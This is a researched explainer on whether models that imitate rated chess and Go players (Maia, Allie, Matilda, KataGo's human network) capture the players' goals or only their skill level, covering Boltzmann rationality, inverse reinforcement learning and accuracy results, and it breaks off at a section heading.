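# Does imitating players of varying skill recover their intentions or only their competence level?

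## What would it mean to recover a player's intention and not only their skill?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from records of how people or other programs have acted. Games supply many such records, and researchers have used them to train models that play chess, Go, StarCraft and Minecraft roughly as people do. Some can imitate players of a chosen strength, including their typical mistakes. But a model may copy what players did without capturing what they were trying to achieve. The difference matters outside games too, because one way to teach an AI system what people value is to have it infer this from their behaviour, and people pursue what they value imperfectly.

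A player's move may reveal little about the intention behind it. In the first game of the 1972 World Chess Championship, Bobby Fischer had a level endgame against Boris Spassky when he captured a pawn with his bishop. Spassky trapped the bishop by advancing one pawn. Fischer got two pawns for it and eventually lost the game. Garry Kasparov and others suggested that Fischer had worked out an escape for the bishop but overlooked a reply near the end of it. Anatoly Karpov thought Fischer was trying to show that Spassky could not simply hold a draw. Fischer told his assistant that the television cameras had distracted him into playing too fast. In other games, players sacrifice a piece for an attack or some other advantage, or occasionally give one up because they mean to lose. *What is a Sandbagger?*, a Chess.com help page, describes players who lose on purpose so that they can enter tournaments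 against weaker opponents. Some of them give away the queen before resigning, to make the loss look like a blunder or a slip of the mouse.

A model that gave Fischer's capture a high probability would have predicted him correctly on every one of these accounts.

### What an imitator learns from

A demonstrator is a person or program whose recorded behaviour a model learns from. A policy is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in situation s. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrators' recorded actions, with no reward signal. Given recorded positions sᵢ and the moves aᵢ that people played in them, training adjusts the model to raise the sum of log π(aᵢ | sᵢ). For a position that many people have faced, the sum is highest when the model's probability for each move equals the frequency with which people played it.

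Suppose that 100 players reached the same position and 30 of them made a losing capture. Ten miscounted, ten followed a plan that does not work, and ten were throwing the game. A policy trained to imitate them scores best by giving the capture a probability of 30 per cent, and the same would be true if all 30 had miscounted. The players' reasons can still affect its predictions indirectly if it also receives the earlier moves. Someone who is throwing a game has probably made other odd moves already, and someone who is attacking the king has been moving pieces towards it, so the model can gain accuracy by learning such patterns. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, found that adding the last six moves of each side improved their predictions by about 3 percentage points. This is consistent with past moves containing traces of a plan, but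 they also contain other information, such as which part of the board the players were looking at.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues based their model, Maia, on the network design of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They trained Maia on human games to predict the move a person made next, whereas AlphaZero's network predicts the best move. They trained nine versions, each on players from one band of ratings.

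A rating, such as Elo in chess or MMR in StarCraft, is a number for playing strength computed from wins and losses. Beating a strong opponent raises it more than beating a weak one. Many of these studies use games from Lichess, a free chess site. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* warns against reading ratings as absolute quantities, because they estimate how often one player will beat another within the same pool. A rating therefore measures results without recording how a player got them.

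Skill conditioning means giving a model a rating as input so that it imitates players of that strength. One model can then do the work of Maia's nine. Its successor Maia-2 learned from 169 million games, according to *Maia-2* (2024), and sorts ratings into 11 categories, each with its own learned list of numbers that alters how the network processes the board. Maia-3 goes further and places all ratings on a straight line between two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for strong. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) gives the rule for a rating k:

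e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

A rating of 1200 becomes a mixture of 76 per cent "weak" and 24 per cent "strong", and a rating of 2100 becomes a mixture of 58 and 42 per cent. The user can change the rating without changing any of the network's weights. The rating doesn't encode a player's aims, so the rating input is the same for two players rated 1500 even if one attacks the king at every chance and the other heads for quiet endgames.

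### Goal, plan and limits

In a game, "intention" can mean a goal or a plan. A goal is what a demonstrator is ultimately trying to achieve, which in chess is normally to win. A plan is an intermediate aim, such as attacking the king in chess or building an early army in StarCraft. Players also have limits. They overlook replies, misjudge positions and run short of time. These limits cause errors, which can make a good plan fail, though a bad plan can also fail when the player calculates carefully. Some errors are scattered slips, while others are systematic, meaning that many demonstrators make them.

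Researchers usually formalise a goal as a reward function, which scores states or actions by how well they serve the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add a planner, the process that turns a reward function R into a policy π. They write this as p(R) = π, where the planner p contains all of a person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only π and wants to infer R, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone does not determine how to split π into p and R.

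Plans are hard to place in this scheme. An attack on the king is a step towards winning, so it belongs to the planner. But an analyst who watched only the attacking phase of many games could fit the moves well with a reward for having pieces near the enemy king. That reward would stop fitting once the same players traded queens and went for an endgame. So a model might capture either a player's plan or the goal behind it without capturing the other.

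The difference between intention and skill is easier to see when the goal changes but the board stays the same. In antichess, players must capture whenever they can, and the first to lose all their pieces wins. Leaving the queen where the opponent can take it is usually a serious mistake in chess but often a good move in antichess. Lichess has published more than 36 million rated antichess games, and behavioural cloning works the same way on them as on ordinary chess games. Nothing in the method identifies which players were trying to give checkmate and which were trying to lose all their pieces.

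### The Boltzmann model

To infer a goal from imperfect play, an analyst needs some assumption about how imperfect it is. The most common is the Boltzmann model, which assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often. *LESS is More* (2020) describes it as a model that "formalizes intent via a reward function". In the form that Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give, the probability of an action a in a given situation is

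π(a) ∝ exp(β · R(a))

where R(a) is the reward of the action and β measures how reliably the person picks good ones. At β = 0 choices are uniformly random, and as β grows towards infinity they approach perfection, as *Human irrationality* (2021) explains.

In this example, the rewards for three chess moves are the player's chances of winning after each one, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.20. With β = 10, the exponentials are exp(6) ≈ 403, exp(5.5) ≈ 245 and exp(2) ≈ 7. Dividing each by their sum, 655, gives the probabilities in the last column.

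| Move | Winning chance | β = 0 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 33% | 42% | 62% |
| B | 0.55 | 33% | 38% | 37% |
| C | 0.20 | 33% | 19% | 1% |

The player with β = 10 often picks B over A, which barely lowers the chance of winning, and almost never plays C. The player with β = 2 plays C about one time in five. On average, the more reliable player's chance of winning is about 2 percentage points below the best available, and the less reliable player's is nearly 10 points below. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) uses this sort of shortfall to justify the formula. If an analyst assumes only that a person settles for an expected reward some amount below the best available, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that adds no further assumptions, and each size of shortfall corresponds to exactly one β.

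The model is still standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare a language model's answers and a program infers a reward function from their choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that practitioners usually treat β as a fixed number.

Using the formula to infer rewards from choices is difficult because only the product β · R affects the choices. Rewards of 3.0, 2.75 and 1.0 with β = 2 produce exactly the last column of the table, so the choices alone cannot distinguish a reliable player with mild preferences from an unreliable one with strong preferences. In chess, winning chances run from 0 to 1, which provides the missing scale.

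Systematic errors are a bigger problem. Suppose move C captures a pawn, the refutation comes three moves later, and most players rated 1100 miss it and choose C. With any positive β, the formula gives A a higher probability than C. An analyst who trusted the formula and did not know the rules of chess would therefore conclude that these players prefer the position after C to the one after A. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general point that repeated suboptimal actions distort the inference. Jacob and colleagues say the problem is that the formula depends only on an action's true value, not on how hard that value is to work out, and they replace the random noise with a limited search.

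Lowering β also resembles raising a model's sampling temperature, a common way to make it play worse. A higher temperature makes the model's choices more varied, and a lower one brings it closer to always taking its top choice. Mathematically, temperature acts as 1/β on the model's own scores. Raising it spreads errors over all the alternatives, regardless of which ones tempt human players, whereas skill conditioning can learn the particular errors those players make.

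### Three tests of recovery

"Recovering" what players were doing can mean at least three things, and they get harder in order.

The prediction test measures how well a model predicts what players do, usually by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's top choice is the move the human played. Blunders are the most informative cases, because strong and weak players agree on many easy moves. The University of Toronto CSSLab, the group behind Maia, reports that when a person makes a severe blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than 25 per cent of the time. The group had thought weak play might be just good play mixed with random blunders, which would have been unpredictable. The result is therefore good evidence that many human errors follow patterns that a model can learn. It is hardly evidence about players' aims, because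 the test gives the same credit for predicting a blunder as for predicting a sacrifice.

The hidden-knowledge test checks whether a model holds information about better play that its output does not show. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe two possibilities for Maia-2 when the rating input is low. The network may represent less about the position, or it may represent the same things and use them differently. To find out which, they keep the board and the weights fixed, vary only the rating, and apply linear probes, which are simple classifiers that test whether information can be read from a model's internal state. If a probe showed, for example, that the network represents a threat to a piece but still outputs the move that ignores it, the model's competence would exceed the competence it displays. This would not show what the weak player intended, because Maia-2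 also learned from strong players' games, and its information about better play may have come from them.

The goal test is the hardest. A model or method passes if it yields a goal, separate from the players' errors, that a more competent planner could pursue better than the players did. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this directly by inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. It can often justify only a feasible reward set, meaning all reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour and the stated assumptions about its quality. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reward function is useful because a system may have to outperform the people it learned from, work in new environments, or be open to inspection. In chess, one could test this by inferring a reward function only from the games of players rated 1100, giving it to a program that searches deeply, and seeing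 whether the program tries to checkmate. If the inferred reward function included a common blunder as a preference, the stronger program would make that blunder more reliably than the players did.

### Why games, and which games

Games suit these tests because the answer can be checked. McIlroy-Young and colleagues chose chess because programs already play it better than any person, websites record each decision along with its exact context, and the players range from beginners to world champions. Lichess reports more than 7 billion rated games of standard chess in its open database.

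Chess engines, the programs that analyse positions, can also grade every move. The engine Stockfish expresses an advantage in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, and Lichess converts an advantage of c centipawns into a percentage chance of winning:

Win% = 50 + 50 · (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · c)) − 1)

In an equal position, losing 300 centipawns, about the value of a bishop, lowers a player's winning chance from 50 to about 25 per cent. For a player who is ahead by 1000 centipawns, the same loss lowers it only from about 97.5 to 93 per cent. McIlroy-Young and colleagues, who used their own conversion table, count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's winning chance by at least 10 percentage points, so losing the bishop is a blunder in the first case but not in the second.

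These grades also have limits. Lichess points out that Stockfish can measure how sound a move is but not how difficult it was to find. The site calibrates its winning chances on games between players rated 2300, so the formula overstates how much a lost bishop matters between two beginners.

Because a chess player's goal is known, we can test whether a model of human error explains their play, which we couldn't do if the goal were unknown. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. If a model of human error fails on chess players, we have little reason to trust it on people whose goals we don't know.

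Even in chess, players share a goal only approximately. To reduce this problem, McIlroy-Young and colleagues left out the fastest games, in which players often care more about the clock than about the quality of their moves, and from the remaining games they discarded moves made with under 30 seconds left. Players who lose on purpose to lower their rating presumably remain in the data. Still, the rules of chess, Go and StarCraft define winning, so players differ mostly in skill and plans. Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building, leaves the goal to the player. One person digs for diamonds, another builds a house, and someone who walks past a diamond may have failed to notice it or may have been looking for wood. Human values are harder still to infer, because no rulebook defines what people are trying to achieve and no rating measures how well they do it.

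## How closely do chess models reproduce play at a given rating?

In 2020 the best model of human chess matched about half of people's moves. By 2026 the figure had reached 57 per cent, and a single network could imitate players from beginners to masters.

### From nine networks to one

McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained each of Maia's nine networks on 12 million Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band, with the lowest band starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. They then tested the networks on about 500,000 positions from each band, leaving out each side's first five moves, which many players know by heart. The networks matched between 46 and nearly 53 per cent of human moves. Versions of Stockfish limited to different search depths matched between 33 and 41 per cent. The best of eight versions of Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, matched 46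 per cent.

Maia-2 replaced Maia's nine networks with one in 2024. The vectors for the two players' rating categories enter only in its later layers, where they change which features of the position the network uses. Jiao and colleagues have since examined this step with probes and interventions. *Maia-2* reports an average accuracy of 53.3 per cent on Maia's test set, almost 2 percentage points above the best single Maia network. This comparison slightly favours Maia-2, since nobody would use one Maia network for players of every level. Compared with the best Maia network for each of the test's three groups of players, Maia-2's average advantage is about 0.8 points.

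*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, a model that treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. Its training started from the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and used 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes. Allie takes ratings as input through the mixing scheme that Maia-3 later adopted. It also predicts how long a person will think about a move and when a losing player will resign. One version tries out possible continuations before choosing a move, and searches more in positions where it predicts that a person would think for longer.

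In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues tested Maia-3 on the 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had used. Maia-3 reached 57.1 per cent, against 55.9 for Allie with search, with fewer than a quarter as many parameters. A version with only 5 million parameters came within a percentage point of Allie. *Amadeus* (2026), a study of individual players published in September, builds on Maia-3 and still cites the 57.1 per cent figure.

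| Model | Training games | How the rating enters | Accuracy on Allie's test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | 12 million for each of nine networks | A separate network for each band | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 169 million, rapid | One of 11 learned categories | 52.0% |
| Allie (2024) | 91 million, blitz | A mixture of two vectors | 55.7%, or 55.9% with search |
| Maia-3 (2026) | Blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025 | A mixture of two vectors | 57.1% |

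The older models may be slightly better than the table suggests. The test games are blitz, whereas Maia-2 learned from rapid games, which are slower. Zhang and colleagues and Monroe and colleagues also describe the original Maia as using only the current position, although its designers gave it the last six moves of each side. If the later tests left those moves out, they understate its accuracy. But Maia-3's lead over Maia-2 also holds on rapid games. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) found that for players rated 1500 to 1800, the largest Maia-3 matched 55.1 per cent of moves and Maia-2 matched 51.3 per cent.

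### Weak play has patterns of its own

Each Maia network most accurately predicted the moves of players rated at or slightly above the level it was trained on. The 1100 network did best on players in the 1200s and the 1900 network on players in the 1900s. Accuracy fell as players' ratings moved away from that peak. (Maia also plays somewhat above its target rating, as a later section explains.) Every depth-limited version of Stockfish, by contrast, did best on the strongest players in the test, and the deepest versions predicted almost everyone better than the shallower ones did, including players much weaker than the engine.

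A network trained on players rated 1100 matched more than 50 per cent of the moves of players at that rating, while a network trained on players rated 1900 matched only 46 per cent of them. In a fair number of positions, therefore, the most popular move among players rated 1100 must differ from the most popular move among players rated 1900. If weak play were just good play interrupted by random slips, the good move would be the best single guess for both groups, even if players rated 1900 found it 80 per cent of the time and players rated 1100 found it 60 per cent of the time. The two networks would then predict weak players equally well, and every network would do best on the strongest players. The University of Toronto CSSLab concludes that there is an "1100-rated style".

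Players of different levels may also choose differently among equally good moves, so this doesn't yet show that their *mistakes* have patterns. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) trained seven very simple models, one per skill group, to predict a move from only the previous four half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player). The models have no representation of the board and can even propose illegal moves, but they tended to fit games from their own group best. Together, they picked the right group up to 31.7 per cent of the time from the first 16 half-moves of a game, compared with about 14 per cent for guessing. Accuracy fell to 26.8 per cent with the first 100 half-moves. So the choice of opening accounts for a good part of what distinguishes the levels, at least for models this simple.

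Maia's tests excluded each side's first five moves, so openings cannot explain the whole effect. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also studied mistakes directly, training a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder. On test data in which half the moves were blunders, it was right 67.7 per cent of the time when given only the board, and 71.7 per cent when also given the players' ratings, the clock and an engine's evaluation. For positions that more than ten players had reached, a larger network predicted whether over a tenth of those players had blundered, and was right 76.9 per cent of the time.

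These results show that blunders cluster in certain positions, but that would also happen if people slipped at random whenever a position was difficult. Maia's success at predicting the exact move played in severe blunders is better evidence against random slips, because a typical position has at least 20 legal moves and a random guess would rarely be right. Many weak players evidently fall for the same tempting moves, so these errors are systematic.

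### Does the model change sensibly with the rating?

Maia consists of nine separate networks, each trained on players at a different rating level. In the same position, one network might predict the right move, the next a terrible mistake and the one after that the right move again, although real players rarely improve in this way. *Maia-2* therefore tests whether the probability of the correct move, as judged by Stockfish, rises with every step up in rating. It did so in 27 per cent of positions for Maia-2 and only 1 per cent for Maia. Maia-2's prediction switched just once, from a weaker move at all the lower ratings to the best move at all the higher ones, in about 22 per cent of positions, compared with about 17 per cent for Maia.

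A perfect model would not score 100 per cent on the first test. When two moves are almost equally good, players need not choose the one Stockfish ranks higher more often at each higher rating level, and in some positions a little knowledge may make players worse. Maia-2's results are probably smoother partly because all the rating categories share one network. But Maia-2 also predicts human moves more accurately than Maia, so the smoothness did not come at the expense of accuracy.

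Changing the rating of the player to move altered up to 22 per cent of Maia-2's predicted moves, while changing the opponent's rating altered at most 6 per cent. The smaller effect is still interesting, because someone who simply looks for the best move has no use for the opponent's rating. People may take more risks against a stronger opponent or play more solidly against a weaker one, and either would be a kind of plan. But the model's predictions would shift in the same way if people merely got nervous.

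These tests measure competence. They show that Maia-2 has learned how people's choices get closer to Stockfish's as their ratings rise, but they provide little evidence of why a player at any particular rating chose a move.

### Why accuracy stalls near 50 per cent for weaker players

Maia-3's improvement over earlier models is largest for strong players. Monroe and colleagues think the accuracy of predicting weak and intermediate players' moves can't rise much above around 50 per cent. Their main evidence is that enlarging the network improves predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones. They suggest that weak players' moves are simple enough for a small model to learn but too inconsistent for any model to predict reliably. Strong players are more consistent, but their moves are harder to work out, so a better model could still predict them more accurately.

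A model with the correct probability for every move may still match only 50 per cent of the moves people play. If half the players in a position choose move A, 30 per cent choose B and 20 per cent choose C, a model with exactly these probabilities will name A and be right half the time. No model without further information could do better. A model that gave A a probability of 99 per cent would get the same score, even though it badly misrepresents the players. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move-matching accuracy for ignoring how much human choices naturally vary.

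Log loss avoids this problem. It is the average of −log π(a | s) over the moves people played, so a model does well only if its probabilities are realistic. Researchers often report its exponential, perplexity. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely moves. Maia-2 has a perplexity of 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best Maia network. Its improvement looks larger by this measure than by accuracy.

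Every model in this line predicts bad moves less accurately than good ones, partly because a blunder is usually a minority choice. If 30 per cent of players make the same mistake and 60 per cent play the right move, the model's top choice should be the right move. Accuracy counts only the top choice, so the model will miss every one of the mistakes, however well it represents them. Maia-2 assigns higher probabilities than Maia to the moves people played, and its advantage is greater for blunders and smaller errors than for the best moves.

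Move-matching accuracy is also a poor guide to playing strength. Zhang and colleagues had versions of Allie play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Without search, and with its rating input set to match each opponent, Allie performed at a rating of 2136 against opponents rated 2500. With search, it performed at 2528. By the usual rating formula, a gap that wide means the stronger side should score about 90 per cent against the weaker. Yet search raised accuracy over the whole test set by only 0.2 percentage points. It improved prediction mainly above a rating of 2300, and a few moves per game can settle the result without changing average accuracy much. Across all levels, Allie with search came within 49 rating points of its opponents on average, compared with 127 without search and 146 for Maia. If "reproducing play at a given rating" means winning and losing as often as people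 at that rating do, Allie with search comes close, although its top choice differs from the human move more than 40 per cent of the time.

### Do past moves reveal plans or habits?

Weak players seem more unpredictable when a model sees only the current position. Maia used earlier moves as input, but Maia-2's designers dropped them, arguing that the current position contains everything a player needs in theory and that past moves have little if any effect on people. Monroe and colleagues tested this with the 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3. It matched 54.0 per cent of moves without past positions and 55.4 per cent with the last seven. The gain was largest for weak players and shrank steadily as ratings rose. Increasing the number of past positions from seven to 31 made no difference.

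Monroe and colleagues mention that past moves might help because players form plans, but they prefer the explanation that the model can infer something about the player from the history. Somebody who has just overlooked an obvious threat may be tired, or weaker than their rating suggests. The history also includes the opponent's last move, and a weak player may respond to that move and ignore the rest of the board.

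The results fit these simpler explanations better. Plans often last longer than seven half-moves, so a longer history should help if the model were using them. Strong players also presumably plan more, yet the history helps least for them. This isn't decisive, because a strong player's plan may already be visible in the position, such as in the pawn structure. Monroe and colleagues varied the length of the history, which cannot distinguish a plan from a habit. A better test would take one position that players had reached by different routes, some while preparing an attack and some not, and check whether the model's predictions for the next several moves differ accordingly.

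*Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) reports a larger effect for a model trained on rapid games. Adding the last 20 moves improved accuracy by 5.24 points over the same design with only the current position, and adding the clock improved it by another 2.38. These gains are relative to Otter's own baseline, not Maia-2, so they don't show that Maia-3 could have gained several more points. *Otter* interprets the history as evidence of opening preferences, momentum and tendencies within a game, none of which requires a plan. The clock improved accuracy at every rating level, which again suggests that some of the apparent randomness in people's play comes from circumstances that were missing from earlier models' inputs.

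### Individual players and their style

Weak players may also be hard to predict because they differ from one another. An average over everyone rated 1200 can describe any one of them poorly. Researchers first addressed this by continuing Maia's training on a single person's games, but the method needed about 5,000 games, or roughly 1,000 hours of play. Fewer than 1 per cent of Lichess players have played that many.

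Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced the number of games needed to model an individual player to about 20. Their system, Maia4All, starts from Maia-2 and replaces the 11 rating vectors with a vector for each player. They first retrain the whole model on people with long records, chosen evenly from all levels, to make it sensitive to individual differences. For a new player, a second network finds which of these people play most similarly and blends their vectors into a starting point. Training then adjusts only the new player's vector. With 20 games, accuracy in predicting new players' moves rose from 51.4 to 53.2 per cent. With 500 games it reached 53.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from the first 20. From about 20 games, the system could also identify the right player among 1,100 candidates 89 per cent of the time.

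Players' moves are evidently distinctive enough to identify them, but identifying a player doesn't necessarily explain their choices. Tang and colleagues say they aim to learn a "flawed, human value function", which would mean learning how good each position looks to a particular player. That would help separate the player's aims from their mistakes. However, the team trains only the part of the model that predicts moves, so the resulting policy is more personal but still mixes the player's preferences with their errors.

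Carlson's model, Matilda, goes further in separating style from strength. It leaves Maia-3 unchanged and adds a small network that adjusts the probabilities of Maia-3's 16 most likely moves. The network's inputs include a vector of 32 numbers for each player. Maia-3 already receives the player's rating, so the vector can improve predictions mainly by recording how the player differs from others of the same strength. To check whether the vectors did this, Carlson tried to predict players' ratings from them. The vectors accounted for only 12 per cent of the variation in ratings among club players and 16 per cent among players above 2500.

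The higher figure at the top probably reflects a weakness in Maia-3. Its training data grouped all games above 2600 together, so it had little basis for distinguishing a 2700 player from a 3200 player. In one middlegame position that Carlson tried, the probability of the top move fell from 0.65 to 0.27 at a rating of 3200. The separation also depends on a new vector's starting values. When Carlson started new players from an average for their rating band, an approach similar to Maia4All's, predictions improved immediately, but the vectors then accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in ratings.

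Adding a vector for the individual player reduced log loss by 1.39 per cent for players rated 1000 to 1250, and the benefit fell steadily with rating to 0.28 per cent for those rated 2250 to 2500. This supports the idea that weak play is hard to predict partly because weak players differ from one another. Among players above 2500, the benefit was greatest in the opening and on quiet pawn moves and castling. It disappeared when players had less than ten seconds left. That may be because players usually run short of time late in the game, where the vector helped little anyway, rather than because they need time to show their style.

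Carlson calls style "a preference among reasonable moves", which fits the results for strong players, where adding the style vector improved the probabilities but hardly changed which move ranked first. The vector therefore captures more than skill level, but it does not identify a player's goal. Someone whose vector favours attacking moves may enjoy attacking for its own sake, or may have learned that they win more games that way. Enjoyment would belong in the reward function and experience in the planner, but the vector could be identical in both cases.

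### Where the information about winning comes from

All four models in the table predict both the next move and the result of the game. The part of the network that predicts the result, called the value head, learns from the recorded results, which Maia-2, for instance, encodes as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The value head shares most of the network with the part that predicts moves, so the results also shape the internal representation used to predict moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues weighted the two tasks equally in training, while Monroe and colleagues gave result prediction a weight of 0.1.

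Allie learned its value estimates from the results of games, which goes beyond behavioural cloning in the strict sense because a label that records who won is very close to a reward signal. Zhang and colleagues found that these estimates predict results about as well as Stockfish's evaluations do, although Allie learned them without any engine's help. If the same network were trained on antichess, it would learn from the labels that losing all one's pieces is good, whether or not the moves alone would have revealed this. Ratings add further information about results, since they are computed from wins and losses. Testing how much the moves reveal by themselves would require training the same network without ratings or a value head and then looking in it for information about who is winning.

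The same point applies to Allie's success against players rated 2500. Its search used value estimates learned from human games to choose better moves than the model would have without search. This resembles the goal test from the previous section, in which a better planner pursues a goal learned from imperfect players. But here nobody had to infer the goal from the players' behaviour, because the game records included the results.

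Matilda gets information about the goal of winning from a chess engine. For games by very strong players, Carlson gave it Stockfish's scores for the candidate moves. In a controlled comparison, these scores reduced log loss by 2.3 per cent for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6 per cent for those above 3000. When the move Maia-3 rated most likely was at least 100 centipawns worse than the best candidate, players above 3000 chose a different move 83 per cent of the time. An engine built only to win therefore helps predict these players' moves, as one would expect if they are trying to win and calculate well enough to find strong moves. It is still unclear whether the scores would help with ordinary players, because Carlson supplied few of them for games below 2800 and none below 2500.

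## What do imitators learn from ranked players in Go and StarCraft?

As in chess, nearly all the recorded players in Go and StarCraft II are trying to win, and a player's rank or rating shows roughly how good they are at it. But researchers have given models of these games some inputs that the chess models lack, including the game's year, its result and the player's strategy.

### KataGo's human network

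In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Amateur ranks run from about 20 kyu, for near-beginners, to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan up to 9 dan. KataGo is an open-source program that learned Go by playing against itself and is far stronger than any person. In July 2024 its developer, David Wu, added a second network, which he trained on many human games. This single network covers players of all ranks and many historical periods, according to KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis*. Like the chess models, the network learned to predict the results of games as well as the moves.

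The user chooses whom to imitate by setting a profile. For amateurs, the profile is a rank from 20 kyu to 9 dan, with either the opening style of 2016 or a modern one. The user can also give Black and White different ranks, and the network then predicts how each would play knowing that the other is stronger or weaker. For professionals, the profile is a year between 1800 and 2023.

In one of Wu's examples, an early version of the network predicted different moves for different ranks in the same position. For a 20 kyu player, it predicted a move that follows White and places a stone in contact with White's. For 1 dan players it favoured moves that make good local shape, and for 9 dan players it favoured a strike at a specific weak point, which KataGo's analysis confirmed as one of the best moves.

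Changing the year can matter as much as changing the rank. In the forum thread *KataGo v1.15.x*, Wu describes a sharp shift in how the network predicts professionals will use the 3-3 invasion, a way of taking a corner. The shift comes around 2017 and 2018, when programs like AlphaZero were changing how people opened the game. Professionals wanted to win both before and after, so presumably their beliefs about the opening changed. Someone who inferred their goals from the moves alone might wrongly conclude that they had started to care more about corners.

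Older methods of making a Go program play at a human level weaken a strong engine. *Go/Baduk/Weiqi playing and teaching app with a variety of AIs*, a page about the teaching program KaTrain, lists several. One analyses the position at full strength and then chooses among moves according to how many points each is likely to lose, so its mistakes are mostly small. This is close to the Boltzmann model, so it misses the particular mistakes that players of a given rank are tempted to make, whereas the human network can learn them. A player in *KataGo v1.15.x* complained that some weakened bots play almost perfectly most of the time and then lose the game with a silly blunder.

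KataGo's documentation also has a recipe for play that keeps a human style but is stronger than the chosen rank. It picks a move a with probability

p(a) ∝ h(a) · exp(u(a) / 0.5)

where h(a) is the human network's probability for the move and u(a) is the main engine's evaluation, which combines the chance of winning with the score. Suppose 60 per cent of players at some rank find the right move, and 40 per cent make a blunder that costs 1 unit of u, or roughly 50 percentage points of winning chance. The formula lowers the blunder's probability from 40 to about 8 per cent. This is a Boltzmann model with β = 2, weighted by what people tend to play. It separates human habits from the pursuit of winning quite neatly, but the second part comes from an engine that learned by self-play, not from the human games.

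### How accurate is it, and how strong?

Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, tested KataGo HumanSL on 1,000 games at each rank from Fox Go, an online server. As with Maia, the settings at or near a player's own rank predicted that player best. Move-matching accuracy rose from 40.0 per cent at 16 kyu to 56.3 per cent at 9 dan. The stronger self-play network was generally less accurate at predicting people. On professional games from 2022, however, blending the two networks raised accuracy from 56.6 to 58.6 per cent, so the self-play network supplied something that the human network had missed.

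Hsueh and Ikeda also found that the network places stones much further from the opponent's last move than people do. They measured the distance as |δx| + |δy| + max(|δx|, |δy|), where δx and δy are the horizontal and vertical gaps, so a directly adjacent stone is at distance 2. They then reduced the probability of distant moves, choosing the size of the correction separately for each rank.

| Rank | Average distance, people | Average distance, network | Accuracy | Accuracy after correction |
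|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 kyu | 6.6 | 11.6 | 40.0% | 46.8% |
| 7 kyu | 6.8 | 10.7 | 46.6% | 51.8% |
| 1 kyu | 7.2 | 10.7 | 47.4% | 51.9% |
| 3 dan | 7.6 | 10.6 | 49.7% | 53.4% |
| 9 dan | 8.8 | 10.4 | 56.3% | 57.8% |

In one game between 1 kyu players, Black and White had been fighting on the right side for several moves, and White answered Black's last stone by playing next to it. The network gave this move a probability of 8 per cent and a big move elsewhere 72 per cent. After the correction, White's actual move ranked first, at 41 per cent.

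Part of this gap may come from a setting in KataGo's analysis engine, which normally ignores the moves that led to a position. KataGo's documentation recommends changing this when imitating people, because they respond to recent moves. Hsueh and Ikeda describe the network as working without the last few positions, and they do not mention changing the setting. If the network did not receive the last move, the correction restored some of the missing information. Either way, the benefit is greatest for weak players, as it was when Maia-3 received past positions. Players at 16 kyu seem to have a strong habit of answering the last move nearby, and it would be a mistake to read a plan into it.

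As in chess, matching a rank's moves does not guarantee matching its strength. To imitate a given rank, KataGo's documentation recommends choosing moves at random in proportion to the network's probabilities, without any search. Even a little search makes the program stronger than that rank, because search solves tactical problems that weaker players would miss. At high dan ranks, the network without search starts to play below the rank it imitates. Wu compares its predictions at those ranks to a top player's "first instinct with no reading", where "reading" is the Go term for calculating ahead.

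Hsueh and Ikeda checked this by setting the network to 8 kyu, 3 kyu and 2 dan and playing it against programs of about the same ranks. When it always played its top move, it won between 82.5 and 97.5 per cent of its games (a later section explains why this makes an imitator stronger). When it sampled moves in proportion to their probabilities, it won between 24.5 and 38.5 per cent. They suggest that sampling was too weak because the network is imperfect and a single terrible move can lose a game. With the distance correction in place, they got close to an even score by raising each probability to a power between 1.05 and 1.20 and rescaling, which is equivalent to a sampling temperature between about 0.83 and 0.95. Human opponents would have been better, but arranging enough games was impractical. Even so, the rank input evidently does not fix the program's strength, because the same predictions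 can produce play well above or below that rank depending on how moves are chosen from them.

### What do engine scores add?

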